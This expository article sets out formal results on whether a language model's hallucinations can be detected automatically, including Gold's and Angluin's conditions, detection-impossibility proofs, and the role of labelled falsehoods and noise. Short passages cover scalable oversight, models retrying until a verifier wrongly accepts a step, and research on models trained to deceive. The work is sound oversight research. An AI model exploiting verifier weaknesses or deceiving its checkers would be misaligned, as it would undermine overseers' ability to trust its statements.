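# Formal limits on automatically verifying that a model's statements are true

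## What automatic truth-checking means and how it is modelled

A language model learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and produces new text that follows them. Some of the new text is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are commonly called hallucinations.

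Automatic truth-checking means using a procedure to catch a model's false statements, without a person weighing each one. The procedure may be a small classifier, a second language model, a search through reference works, or a program that checks formal proofs. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, writes that the principles of machine learning justify trust in a model's fluent prose, but nothing comparable justifies trust in what the prose asserts. Computer scientists have tried to prove when a checker could provide that missing justification and when no checker could.

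Companies that build the most capable models have a practical reason to care whether a model's statements can be checked automatically. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for an expert to follow. They propose oral examinations of the staff responsible, which cover only a sample of the work.

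The older worry about checking a model's statements is that it is difficult, a problem known as scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of training AI with only limited human supervision. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for techniques by which less capable systems oversee more capable ones, and notes that these might not scale to superhuman systems. One such technique is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In every such scheme, a human or automatic checker has to tell good work from bad, even though it may not have been able to produce that work itself.

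### Four tasks

"Checking whether a model tells the truth" covers at least four different tasks, and a proof about one may have little bearing on the others.

The smallest truth-checking task is to judge a single statement. Kalai and colleagues call deciding whether a plausible string of text is valid or an error the Is-It-Valid problem. A procedure that accepts or rejects one item like this is a verifier.

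A verifier can also judge a chain of reasoning by checking whether each step follows from the steps before it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models this as a series of yes-or-no judgements. The verifier first receives the problem and the first step, and answers whether that step follows. It then receives the problem with the first two steps and judges the second, and so on to the end. If every answer is yes, the verifier accepts the chain. Otherwise, the first no marks where the reasoning went wrong. The definition doesn't require the chain to reach a solution, so a verifier may correctly accept a chain of valid steps that never solves the problem.

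Certifying a whole model is far more demanding than checking a single statement. It requires a detector, a procedure that determines whether the model could ever produce a falsehood. A single falsehood among billions of truths fails the model. A perfect verifier for single statements would not be enough, because a model may be able to produce infinitely many statements, which cannot all be checked.

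People would often settle for knowing how frequently a model errs. Kalai and colleagues define the error rate as the probability that a statement drawn from the model is an error, and ordinary sampling can estimate it. Suppose an expert checks 300 randomly drawn statements and finds every one true. If the real error rate were 1% or higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049). This is useful evidence about the error rate, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular unchecked statement is true.

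Even "how often" a model errs has more than one meaning. A model that errs only at its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th outputs, and so on through the powers of two, never stops making errors, but its error rate approaches zero. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study such cases and distinguish the share of occasions on which a model errs from the share of its distinct outputs that are wrong. These two shares can differ widely. If a model repeats one true sentence 99 times between new falsehoods, it errs 1% of the time, but nearly all its distinct outputs are false.

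### A world of four statements

The formal models reduce all this to sets. Imagine a harbour with one ferry, and suppose that only four statements about it can be made. Three timetables are possible, and each amounts to a candidate world:

| Statement | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry sails on Monday | true | true | true |
| The ferry sails on Tuesday | true | true | false |
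| The ferry sails on Wednesday | false | true | false |
| The ferry sails on Thursday | false | false | true |

In this theory, a "language" is a set of statements, so World 1 is the language that contains only the Monday and Tuesday statements. One of the candidates is the real world, and its set of true statements is the target language, K. In this example, the real world is World 1. The output set, G, contains every statement that the model under test can produce. Here, the model can say that the ferry sails on Monday and that it sails on Wednesday. The Wednesday statement is in G but not in K, so it is a hallucination. A model is free of hallucinations exactly when every statement in G is also in K, written G ⊆ K.

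Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model this setup as a game. The detector has the full list of candidate worlds but does not know which is real. An adversary, which represents the worst case, picks K and G and then gives the detector examples one at a time. After each example, the detector may ask finitely many questions of two kinds: whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate world, and whether the model can produce a given statement. It may not ask whether a statement is true in the real world. It must then guess whether the model hallucinates.

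The outcome of the game depends on the kind of examples used. Positive examples are true statements, which the adversary may repeat and present in any order, as long as every true statement eventually appears. Negative examples are false statements labelled "false". In the version of the game that includes them, the stream contains every statement with its correct label. The distinction goes back to a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold. In its abstract, as reproduced by the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, he called the unlabelled stream a text and the labelled one an informant.

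In the harbour example, the detector receives only positive examples, with the Monday and Tuesday statements repeating forever. The Tuesday statement eliminates World 3. The examples can never eliminate World 2, because every statement true in World 1 is also true in World 2. A sensible detector might guess the smallest world that fits the examples so far. It would then settle on World 1 and correctly report that the model hallucinates. If World 2 were the real one, the Wednesday statement would eventually appear and the detector would change its guess. This strategy therefore ends up right in all three worlds, but in World 1 the detector never gets proof that it is right. A single negative example, stating that "the ferry sails on Wednesday" is false, would provide that proof by ruling out World 2.

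With three worlds this strategy is safe. With infinitely many it can break down, and the impossibility proof for true examples starts from there.

### Two kinds of guarantee

The detector at the harbour succeeds "in the limit", which means that from some finite step onward all its guesses are correct. No one need know in advance when that step will come, and nothing signals its arrival (in William James's words, "no bell tolls"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one by one, declares after the first black one that all ravens are black, and keeps to this unless a raven of another colour appears. The ornithologist eventually settles on the right answer whatever colour the ravens are, but if they are all black, can never be certain of it.

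The same entry separates hypotheses that evidence can refute from those that it can verify. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, since one white raven refutes it but no finite number of black ones establishes it. The same is true of "This model never errs" if the evidence includes labelled falsehoods and the model's possible outputs are unlimited. One labelled falsehood that the model can produce refutes the claim, but no finite run of successes proves it. A guarantee in the limit is therefore little help to someone deciding today whether to release a model. Studying what is possible in the limit is mostly useful for negative results, because a detector that cannot succeed even with unlimited time cannot succeed by a deadline.

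For guarantees from a finite sample, Balcan and colleagues use the standard form, which theorists call "probably approximately correct". It starts with a tolerated error rate ε and a tolerated risk δ of exceeding that rate, say 1% and 5%. After training on a set number of labelled examples, the verifier will, with probability at least 1 − δ, err on at most a fraction ε of new cases. Unlike a guarantee in the limit, this one specifies how many examples are enough, but it always allows some error and assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples.

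That last assumption is fragile when the verifier and the model work together, because a model that learns a step was rejected will try others until one passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one faulty chain in a hundred. After 300 independent faulty attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is about 95%, although its average accuracy has not changed. Retries may also become unlike anything in the training sample, and then the one-in-a-hundred rate no longer applies. Balcan and colleagues therefore also define a stricter goal, which requires the verifier to accept no faulty chains for most problems.

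A verifier needs to be both sound, meaning that it never or almost never accepts something false, and complete, meaning that it accepts what is true, or some stated share of it. Each is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. A claim about one therefore means little without a claim about the other. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify* that the two failures also differ in the harm they do. When a verifier accepts a bad step, the system builds on it and the error grows, whereas a model whose good step is rejected can often just try again. In law or medicine that is a reason to put soundness first, though a verifier that rejects nearly every correct answer will not stay in use for long.

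### What the models leave out

Karbasi and colleagues assume that every statement is either true or false, that the examples contain no mistakes, that K never changes, and that the detector has unlimited computing power. They defend such simplifications by arguing that a task that is impossible under ideal conditions will be no easier under real ones. This seems right for clean data and unlimited computation. It is less convincing for two other features of the game, which make detection harder than it often is in practice. The detector never learns whether its guesses were correct, and it must treat one error in an infinite output set as failure. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could at least tell when the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. Their defence also doesn't support results that say detection is possible, since success with perfect labels and unlimited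 computation is weak evidence of success without them.

The ferry example contains no denials, such as "the ferry does not sail on Wednesday". If it did, that sentence would appear among the true statements of World 1 and would serve as a negative example. Real text contains many denials, but the general definition allows them without requiring them. How far a proof about true examples applies to real text therefore depends partly on which sets of statements count as candidate worlds.

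Truth also depends on time and context. A summer timetable may make the Wednesday statement true. Attaching a date to each statement fixes the definition, but it gives the detector no information about next summer. The basic game also has no prompts, although "on Tuesday" is a correct reply to some questions and a wrong one to others. Kalai and colleagues address this by judging pairs of prompt and response, but acknowledge that prompts can omit context, as when a user asks about phones and means landlines. Their definition also counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as one that is entirely invented. Vague sentences fall outside the scheme. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats truthfulness as requiring a meaningful and unambiguous sentence, and distinguishes agreement with the world from agreement with a context such as a story.

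Finally, K contains truths but not beliefs, so a false statement in this framework is not necessarily a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty in language models, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to accept. By this definition, a model that sincerely repeats a common misconception is hallucinating, not lying. A model could also lie by saying something true that it wrongly believes is false, and a truth-checker would rightly accept that statement.

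A checker that compares a model's statements with the world does not need to know what the model believes. Establishing that is a separate, hard problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say the sky is green. The model may still represent the sky as blue, it may have come to "believe" what it says, or it may have acquired a reflex with no belief behind it. The paper surveys seven families of models trained to deceive and finds little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty has no workable definition when nobody can tell what a model takes to be true.

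Two correct proofs can seem to contradict each other because they model truth-checking differently. One may concern a detector that receives only true statements, while the other concerns a verifier that trains on labelled reasoning. They may also require different guarantees, such as that errors stop entirely or that they stay under 1%. What a theorem implies therefore depends on what information the checker receives, what it must decide, and how strong a guarantee it must give.

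## Proofs that true examples alone are not enough

The detector in the harbour example had to choose among three timetables. Now suppose a new ferry service has just started, and the only possible statements about it are "the ferry sails on day 1", "the ferry sails on day 2" and so on without end. If the service stops after day n, exactly the statements 1 to n are true. If it runs forever, all of them are true. The candidate worlds are therefore {1, …, n} for each n, plus the set of all whole numbers from 1 upward.

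Guessing the smallest world that fits the examples, which was safe at the harbour, works here only if the service stops. If it stops after day n, the guess settles on {1, …, n} once day n has appeared. If the service runs forever, the guess keeps growing and is wrong every time. Guessing "forever" from the start also fails, because that guess is wrong in all the other worlds and no true example ever contradicts it.

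### Gold's game and Angluin's condition

In a 1967 paper, Gold studied this difficulty as a problem of language learning. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), he wanted partly to formalise how children acquire language. In his game, an adversary shows a learner the members of a target language one at a time, and after each one the learner guesses which language in a collection of candidates is the target. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some step onward, its guess is correct and no longer changes. The collection is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, however the adversary orders the examples.

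The collection of all finite languages is identifiable because the learner can guess the set of examples seen so far. But Gold proved that adding even one infinite language to that collection makes identification impossible. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out in the survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that this rules out identifying the collection of all regular languages or the collection of all context-free languages. Regular languages are the sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognise, and context-free languages can also describe nested structures such as matched brackets.

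In 1980 Dana Angluin characterized exactly which collections of languages can be learned from true examples alone. Angluin's condition holds if every language in the collection has a tell-tale set. A tell-tale set for a language L is a finite subset of L that is not contained in any smaller candidate, meaning any language in the collection that is a proper subset of L. In the ferry example, {n} is a tell-tale set for the world {1, …, n}, because every smaller world stops before day n. The world in which the ferry sails forever has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of days has a latest day m, and the smaller world {1, …, m} contains the whole set.

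If every candidate has a tell-tale set, a learner can go through a numbered list of candidates at each step and pick the first one that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. The target eventually passes this test and keeps passing it. A wrong candidate earlier in the list could pass forever only if it contained the whole target and the target contained the wrong candidate's tell-tale set. The target would then be a smaller candidate containing that set, which the definition forbids.

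Lange and colleagues also explain why the condition is necessary. If a learner succeeds on L, some finite run of examples from L must fix its guess on L, whatever members of L follow. Otherwise an adversary could present all of L in an order that kept changing the learner's guess, and the learner would never settle. The examples in that run form a tell-tale set. If a candidate that is a proper subset of L contained them all, the adversary could show the run and then continue with members of that smaller candidate only. Because these also belong to L, the learner would keep guessing L and be wrong.

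Angluin proved that a computer program needs slightly more than the existence of tell-tale sets, because they may exist without any program being able to list them. Their existence is enough for a learner with no computational limits. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) also draws attention to this gap.

A collection can be identifiable even if it contains infinitely many nested languages. Let the i-th language contain all multiples of i. The first language contains every number, so it fits any examples, and Karbasi and colleagues use this to show why a learner cannot just discard the languages that the examples contradict. The collection is still identifiable because any language in it that contains i also contains every multiple of i, which makes {i} a tell-tale set for the i-th language. If that language is the target, a learner that guesses the smallest number seen so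 far settles on i as soon as i appears.

Karbasi and colleagues describe detection from true examples as impossible for "most" collections, and *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) says that Angluin's condition excludes "the vast majority of language families". Neither phrase is based on a count, but both fairly describe the standard families in computer science textbooks, such as the regular languages. Useful exceptions include Angluin's pattern languages, in which each language contains all the strings that match a template with blanks. It is a modelling question, not one a theorem can settle, whether the possible states of the real world are more like the regular languages or the pattern languages.

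### Generating truths without identifying the world

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that a model can learn from true examples to produce only truths, even when no learner can work out which world is real. Their generator sees the same stream of examples, but it outputs one statement at each step instead of naming the target. It succeeds if, from some step onward, every output is true and has not yet appeared among the examples. They found a single algorithm that succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages. A collection is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

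The first example uses sequences of evenly spaced integers. Some candidate targets start at a number and go up forever, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, while others extend forever in both directions. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, … until the learner guesses that the target is "all integers from 0 up". The learner has to make this guess eventually, because the stream might continue that way forever. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upward until the guess becomes "all integers from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. The stream eventually covers every integer, so the target is the set of all integers, but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

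A generator given the same stream has an easy task. Once it has seen two different numbers, say 5 and 8, it can correctly output 11, 14, 17 and so on, because every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers. It can keep producing true statements forever without determining where the sequence starts, or whether it has a start at all.

Other collections may offer no new statement that is certain to be true, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm risks outputting a false one. At step t, it considers only the first t candidate languages on its list and drops those that the examples contradict. Of the remaining languages, it picks the last one that is contained in every remaining language before it. It then outputs the first member of that language that has not yet appeared.

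Suppose the list starts with the language of all positive whole numbers, followed by the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4, the multiples of 8 and so on. The target is the multiples of 4, and the examples begin 8, 24, 40, 4. At step 1 the algorithm considers only the language of all positive whole numbers and outputs 1, which is false. At step 2 it moves to the multiples of 2 and outputs 2, which is also false. At step 3 it moves to the multiples of 4 and outputs 4, which is true. The fourth example rules out the multiples of 8, so the algorithm stays with the multiples of 4, outputs 12 and makes no more errors.

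This always works because only finitely many candidates come before the target on the list. Any of them that lacks a true statement drops out when that statement appears. Once all of these have dropped out, the target lies inside every remaining candidate before it, so it passes the algorithm's test. Any language the algorithm picks from further down the list must lie inside the target, so everything in it is true. The algorithm never determines which language is the target.

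Identifying a language from examples can be harder than generating new strings from it, even with only two candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings as an example. However many even-length examples have appeared, the next might have odd length, so no fixed number of examples is enough to identify the target. But a generator can be right from the start by producing only even-length strings, which are in both sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite collection of infinite languages, some number of examples fixed in advance is enough for generation.

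An algorithm that learns to generate true statements may produce an ever narrower part of the truth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that this narrowing is partly unavoidable. If a model has to cover every true statement it has not yet seen, then for most collections (again in the loose sense) it must also produce falsehoods. However, Panigrahi and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei (2026) achieve error-free generation that covers half of the target language, measured along a fixed ordering of all statements. Panigrahi and colleagues also construct an uncountable collection on which an adversary can stop any algorithm from producing a single correct statement.

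### Detection is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection, unlike generation, is as hard as identification. This is because a detector has to judge a set of statements that someone else has chosen, while a generator can keep to safe ones.

In their definition, a collection allows detection in the limit if a single detector ends up right for every target K in the collection, every output set G and every ordering of the true examples. G can be any set of statements, whether or not it matches a candidate world. They prove in Theorem 2.1 that a collection allows detection exactly when it is identifiable, that is, when Angluin's condition holds. The proof shows how to convert a detection procedure into an identification procedure, and vice versa.

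The easier reduction builds a detector out of an identifier. At step t, the detector passes the examples to the identifier, which returns a guess at the target language. The detector then checks the first t statements on a fixed list of all possible statements. If the model can produce any of these statements that is outside the guessed language, the detector outputs "hallucinates", and otherwise it outputs "does not hallucinate".

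The collection of multiples is an example. Suppose the target is the multiples of 3, and the model can produce the multiples of 6 and, wrongly, the number 10. The examples begin 12, 6, 9, 3, so the identifier guesses multiples of 12, then 6, then 6 again, then 3, where it stays. At step 4 the detector has the right target but has tested only the numbers 1 to 4, and it still finds nothing wrong. At step 10 it tests 10, changes its verdict to "hallucinates" and keeps it. If the model had produced only multiples of 6, no test after step 4 could have found a fault. The list of tested statements has to keep growing because no finite number of questions can settle whether one infinite set lies inside another.

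The opposite reduction builds an identifier from a detector, so wherever identification is impossible, detection is too. The identifier treats each candidate world as if it were a model under test. A detector interacts with a model only by querying whether it can produce a given statement, and the identifier can answer that query for a candidate world by checking whether the statement belongs to that world.

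At step t, the identifier takes the first t candidates and discards any that don't contain all the examples. It runs a separate copy of the detector on each remaining candidate, with the true examples as data and the candidate in place of the model. It then guesses the first candidate on the list that the detector clears. If the detector clears none, the identifier guesses arbitrarily and moves on to the next example.

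The guess settles on the target because every candidate before it on the list is eventually ruled out. A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when the adversary shows that statement. A candidate that contains every true statement and some false ones always fits the examples, but a model with that output set would hallucinate, so a working detector must flag it from some step on. The target also always fits the examples, and from some step on the detector must report that it does not hallucinate. Only finitely many candidates precede the target, so after some step the identifier always guesses the target.

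In the harbour case, true examples ruled out World 3 but never World 2. A detector that treated World 2 as a model would have to flag its false Wednesday sailing, which would leave World 1 as the answer. True examples eliminate worlds that are too small or simply different, but they can't reliably eliminate worlds that are too large. The detector has to eliminate those, so no detector that learns from true examples alone can be reliable.

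The models that defeat the detector in this proof can produce every truth and some falsehoods, which together form a complete possible world. A detector may do better against a model that produces a narrower range of statements. In the game with evenly spaced integers, once 5 and 8 have appeared, a model known to produce only 5, 8, 11, 14 and so on is certainly free of hallucinations. Theorem 2.1 excludes a detector that works for every model, but it doesn't exclude successes of this kind.

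### A verdict that never settles

The example of the ferry that may sail forever gives a direct proof that does not rely on identification. Suppose the model can produce every statement of the form "the ferry sails on day n", so that G contains every whole number from 1 up. The model never errs if the service runs forever, but it hallucinates if the service ever stops.

Suppose a detector works for this collection. The adversary begins by showing day 1 over and over. This could be the complete stream for the world {1}, where the service stopped after one day and the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually output "hallucinates". When it does, the adversary switches to day 2 and shows it repeatedly. The stream could now be a complete one for the world {1, 2}, where the model also hallucinates, so the detector must output "hallucinates" again at some later step. The adversary then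 moves on to day 3 and continues this way forever.

Every day eventually appears in this stream, so it is a valid stream for the world in which the ferry never stops. In that world the model is flawless and the correct verdict is "does not hallucinate". But the detector has output "hallucinates" infinitely many times, so there is no step after which all its verdicts are correct, and it fails. A detector can avoid this only if it stops outputting "hallucinates" from some stage on, and then it is wrong forever in the world where the service stops on that day.

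The detector in this argument has complete information about the model and the candidate worlds, and unlimited computing power. It still cannot determine whether day 4 is missing because the service ended on day 3 or because the adversary has not reached it yet. More computing power would not help, which distinguishes this proof from the diagonal arguments about what programs can compute. A labelled falsehood would help immediately, and Karbasi and colleagues prove that a stream with labelled falsehoods makes detection possible for every countable collection.

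The argument also works if the model can produce fewer statements, as long as they cover infinitely many days. For example, a model that could produce only the statements about even-numbered days would still hallucinate in every world where the service stops, and the same adversary would defeat the detector.

Allowing several guesses doesn't help the detector either. In list identification, the learner may name a fixed number of candidates at each step, and only one of them needs to be right. Two guesses are enough for the ferry: the smallest world that fits the examples, and the world in which the ferry sails forever. From some step onward, one of the two is correct. But they imply opposite verdicts on the model, so the detector still can't reach one.

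### Judging one statement, or a finite list

The impossibility depends on certifying infinitely many possible outputs together. A verifier can handle any one fixed statement, such as "the ferry sails on day 40", by rejecting it until it appears among the examples and accepting it from then on. If the statement is true, it must eventually appear, and the verifier is right from that step on; if it is false, it never appears, so the verifier is right throughout. This works for every collection of candidate worlds, including those that fail Angluin's condition, and doesn't require knowing what the candidates are.

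The same rule works when G is any finite list of statements. The detector outputs "hallucinates" until every item on the list has appeared, and "does not hallucinate" afterwards. It does not need to know the list in advance. At step t, it can check which of the first t possible statements the model can produce, and output "hallucinates" if any of those has not yet appeared. When G is finite, this procedure eventually settles on the correct answer.

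When G is infinite, this rule still eventually flags every model that hallucinates, because the false statement is eventually tested and never appears among the examples. But it may also flag a truthful model forever, since there may always be some true statement that the model can produce and that has not yet appeared in the stream. Someone who mainly wants to avoid certifying a bad model can therefore solve that half of the problem, but Theorem 2.1 shows that no detector can solve both halves for every model when the collection is not identifiable.

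The verifier for single statements is still not useful. In the terms of the previous section, it is sound at every step if the examples are clean, but it is complete only in the limit. At any given moment it accepts only the statements that have already appeared in the examples, so it can't recognise a new truth, which is the main thing people want from a checker of new text. The observation does correct a common overreading of the theorem, because a program that flags individual answers for review attempts a different task from the one that Karbasi and colleagues prove impossible.

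Real models also have finite output sets, because their output length is limited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models work with), there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens. The rule for finite lists would eventually give the right verdict on such a model, but too late to be useful. The infinite sets in the theorem are therefore best taken as a stand-in for sets far too large for any collection of examples to cover. That seems a reasonable idealisation, but it means that the theorem does not literally apply to any deployed model. Any argument that it matters in practice has to rest on how slowly verdicts improve, and results about what happens in the limit do not measure that.

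### Example order, random data, queries and prompts

One objection is that nobody in real life arranges true statements in the most misleading order possible, and order does matter. If the ferry's sailings always appeared in sequence, with one new day at each step until the service stopped, the first repeated day would show that the service had ended. The adversary's advantage comes from being able to stall, but stalling doesn't require repetition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's adversary never needs to repeat a number, because it can keep listing larger ones while it waits for the learner's guess. If the detector is a fixed procedure with no randomness, the adversary doesn't have to watch it at work either, because it can calculate the verdicts and write out the whole stream in advance.

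Karbasi and colleagues remark that their result carries over to random data. In the random setting that Kalavasis and colleagues use, an unknown probability distribution generates the examples independently, giving every true statement some chance of appearing and every false statement none. The adversary can't control the order of the examples, but it can still choose their probabilities, which is enough for the ferry example.

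The adversary starts with the world {1}, where every draw is day 1. A working detector must output "hallucinates" with a probability of at least 99% after some number of draws, say 1,000. The adversary then adds day 2, but makes it so rare that it will almost certainly not appear in the first 1,000 draws. In this two-day world, the detector must again reach 99%, perhaps after a million draws. The adversary adds day 3, making it rare enough that it will almost certainly not appear in the first million. The adversary continues this way, keeping the total chance of an early appearance below 1% at each stage, and so constructs a distribution over all the days. The model is truthful in this final world, but at each of these checkpoints the detector outputs "hallucinates" with a probability of at least 98%. With at least that probability, the detector therefore makes infinitely many mistakes.

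This version of the proof shows more clearly that the detector lacks a lower limit on how rare a true statement can be. Suppose the detector were given a minimum of 1% for "the ferry sails on day 5", meaning that the statement, if true, would make up at least 1% of the examples. The chance of a true statement with that minimum not appearing in 1,000 draws would be less than 1 in 20,000, so the detector could treat its absence as evidence that it is false. With a known minimum for every statement, a detector can eventually reach the right verdict with probability 1. Such an assumption may be reasonable for common facts in a large body of text, but it is much less so for obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people, where a true statement may appear once or not at all.

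The detector in Theorem 2.1 has a numbered list of candidate worlds and an oracle that answers questions about each of them. No real checker has either. The impossibility result holds even with this help, but the other half of the theorem relies on it, and nobody knows how to write down such a list for medicine or history.

The questions about the model raise a different difficulty, because most language models assign at least a tiny probability to every possible next token. Under a strict reading, G therefore contains every string, including every falsehood, and the verdict "hallucinates" is correct without any investigation. A sensible definition would count only outputs with at least some minimum probability. But no more than a million outputs can each have a probability of at least one in a million, so for a model that writes without a prompt, G becomes finite and the rule for finite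 lists applies.

If prompts can be arbitrarily long, a model can again have infinitely many likely statements, because it can have a few likely answers to each of infinitely many questions. Adding prompts to the game changes little in the impossibility proof if each pair of prompt and response counts as a single statement. The ferry argument then works with the questions "Does the ferry sail on day 1?", "Does the ferry sail on day 2?" and so on, provided that the examples include only questions whose correct answer is yes, since a correct "no" would serve as a negative example. Kleinberg and Mullainathan similarly extend their positive result to a game in which the adversary supplies a prompt at each step and the generator has to complete it.

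## Proofs about richer data: labels, pairs and reasoning traces

A single statement labelled false can show that the ferry service has ended, which no number of true sailings can show. Karbasi and colleagues based a theorem on this. Other researchers have studied different kinds of extra information, such as pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, or true statements with a record of the reasoning behind them.

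### Labelled falsehoods

Karbasi and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.3 that when the stream contains every statement with its correct label, detection in the limit is possible for every countable collection of candidate worlds, including those that fail Angluin's condition. After each example, the detector checks whether the model can produce any of the statements labelled "false" so far. If so, the detector outputs "hallucinates". Otherwise it outputs "does not hallucinate".

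The proof has two cases. A truthful model can't produce any statement labelled false, so the detector is right about it at every step. A model that hallucinates can produce some false statement, and that statement appears with its label after finitely many steps. From then on, the detector outputs "hallucinates".

Take the model that claims a sailing every day, and suppose the service stops after day 3. The stream might begin with day 2 (true), day 1 (true) and day 7 (false). The detector outputs "does not hallucinate" twice and then switches permanently to "hallucinates". If the service never stops, the label "false" never appears and the detector is right from the start. The adversary can no longer wait for the verdict "hallucinates" and then extend the service. The detector gives this verdict only after the adversary has labelled some day false, and a service that has stopped by day 7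 can't run forever.

The rule doesn't use the list of candidate worlds or any label that reads "true". A source that eventually labels every statement correctly is already a perfect verifier for single statements, for anyone who can wait long enough, and the detector only compares the source's labels with the model's outputs. The proof would also work with a weaker source, as long as the stream always included at least one of a faulty model's errors, correctly labeled. That source would still have to find the error, which is most of what people want a detector to do.

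The theorem doesn't limit how long the detector can take to reach the correct verdict. Suppose the service stops after day 3, and the model claims sailings on days 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. The adversary can label a million other days before it labels day 1,000. Until then, the detector wrongly outputs "does not hallucinate". Only the verdict "hallucinates" is final, so the detector can prove that a model errs but never that it is truthful.

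### Wrong labels and false examples

A single labelling error can also break the rule. If a true statement is mislabelled "false" and a truthful model can produce it, the detector flags that model forever. Mislabelling a false statement as "true" usually does less harm, because the detector can still catch the model by its other errors.

Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong. An example shows that no detector can work for every collection of candidate worlds if even one label may be wrong. Suppose the collection has two worlds, one in which the ferry sails every day and one in which it sails every day except day 5. The model claims that the ferry sails every day, and the data label day 5 false and every other day true. If the second world is the real one, all the labels are correct and the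 model is hallucinating. If the first is real, the label for day 5 is wrong and the model is truthful. The detector receives the same data in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

The problem is that the two worlds differ in only one statement. Suppose that any two candidates differ in at least 2k + 1 statements, and that at most k statements ever get a wrong label. The detector can then guess the first candidate on its list that disagrees with at most k labels. The real world always passes this test. Any other candidate eventually disagrees with at least k + 1 labels, since at most k of its 2k + 1 differences can be mislabelled. The guess therefore settles on the real world, and the detector can test the model against it. Real facts have some of this redundancy. If someone's year of birth is wrong, so is their age at graduation. But many facts are less closely connected to others,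 and a checker that relies on redundancy needs the list of candidate worlds, which the simple rule did not need.

Repeated labelling is another remedy. If only finitely many labels in the whole stream are wrong and every statement returns infinitely often, the detector can use the majority label for each statement. Only finitely many statements are ever mislabelled, and each eventually gets a correct majority, so from some point on every majority is correct. This works for occasional mistakes but not for a misconception that every labeller shares, because the wrong label then returns as often as the statement does.

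A stream of supposedly true statements can also contain errors. Most research on this concerns generation, where the results are much more encouraging. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (Raman and Raman, 2025) proved that a generator still succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages if the adversary adds finitely many unmarked false examples. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) allows false examples to continue forever and true ones to be missing. It proved that generation remains possible for all countable collections if and only if the contaminated share of the stream tends to zero. If the generator must also cover a fixed share of the true statements, success is no longer guaranteed for all countable collections when contamination continues forever, however rare it is.

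None of this carries over to detection. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, show the difference with a collection equivalent to a ferry that sails every day except one, where nobody knows which. If all the examples are true, a learner can guess the earliest day that has not yet appeared, and it eventually settles on the cancelled day. If the adversary can include one false example, it can list every day, including the cancelled one, and this stream fits every candidate world equally well. A model that claims the ferry sails every day except day 3 is truthful in one of those worlds and hallucinates in all the others, so no detector can judge it. A generator can still succeed by naming later and later days, because everything it outputs after passing the cancelled day is true.

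In *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) constructed a collection for which even generation, though possible with clean examples, fails after a single false one. By Raman and Raman's theorem, such a collection must be uncountable. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) covers the case where the number of examples a generator needs must not depend on their order. According to that paper, one false example then makes generation impossible for some collections, but adding any finite number of further false examples makes no difference.

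### Pairs with one true statement

Li and colleagues study a learner that receives two statements at a time and knows only that exactly one of them is true. Every true statement must eventually appear in some pair, but not every false one has to. Such pairs occur in practice when people sort items into two groups and report only that two items belong in different groups, which they may prefer if individual labels are sensitive or expensive.

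On clean data, pairs are weaker than true examples alone, even though every pair contains a falsehood. Suppose the ferry sails either on all odd days or on all even days. One true example shows which. But the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on are correct in both cases, so a learner that receives only these pairs will never find out. A detector that receives only these pairs also can't tell whether a model that claims exactly the odd days is right.

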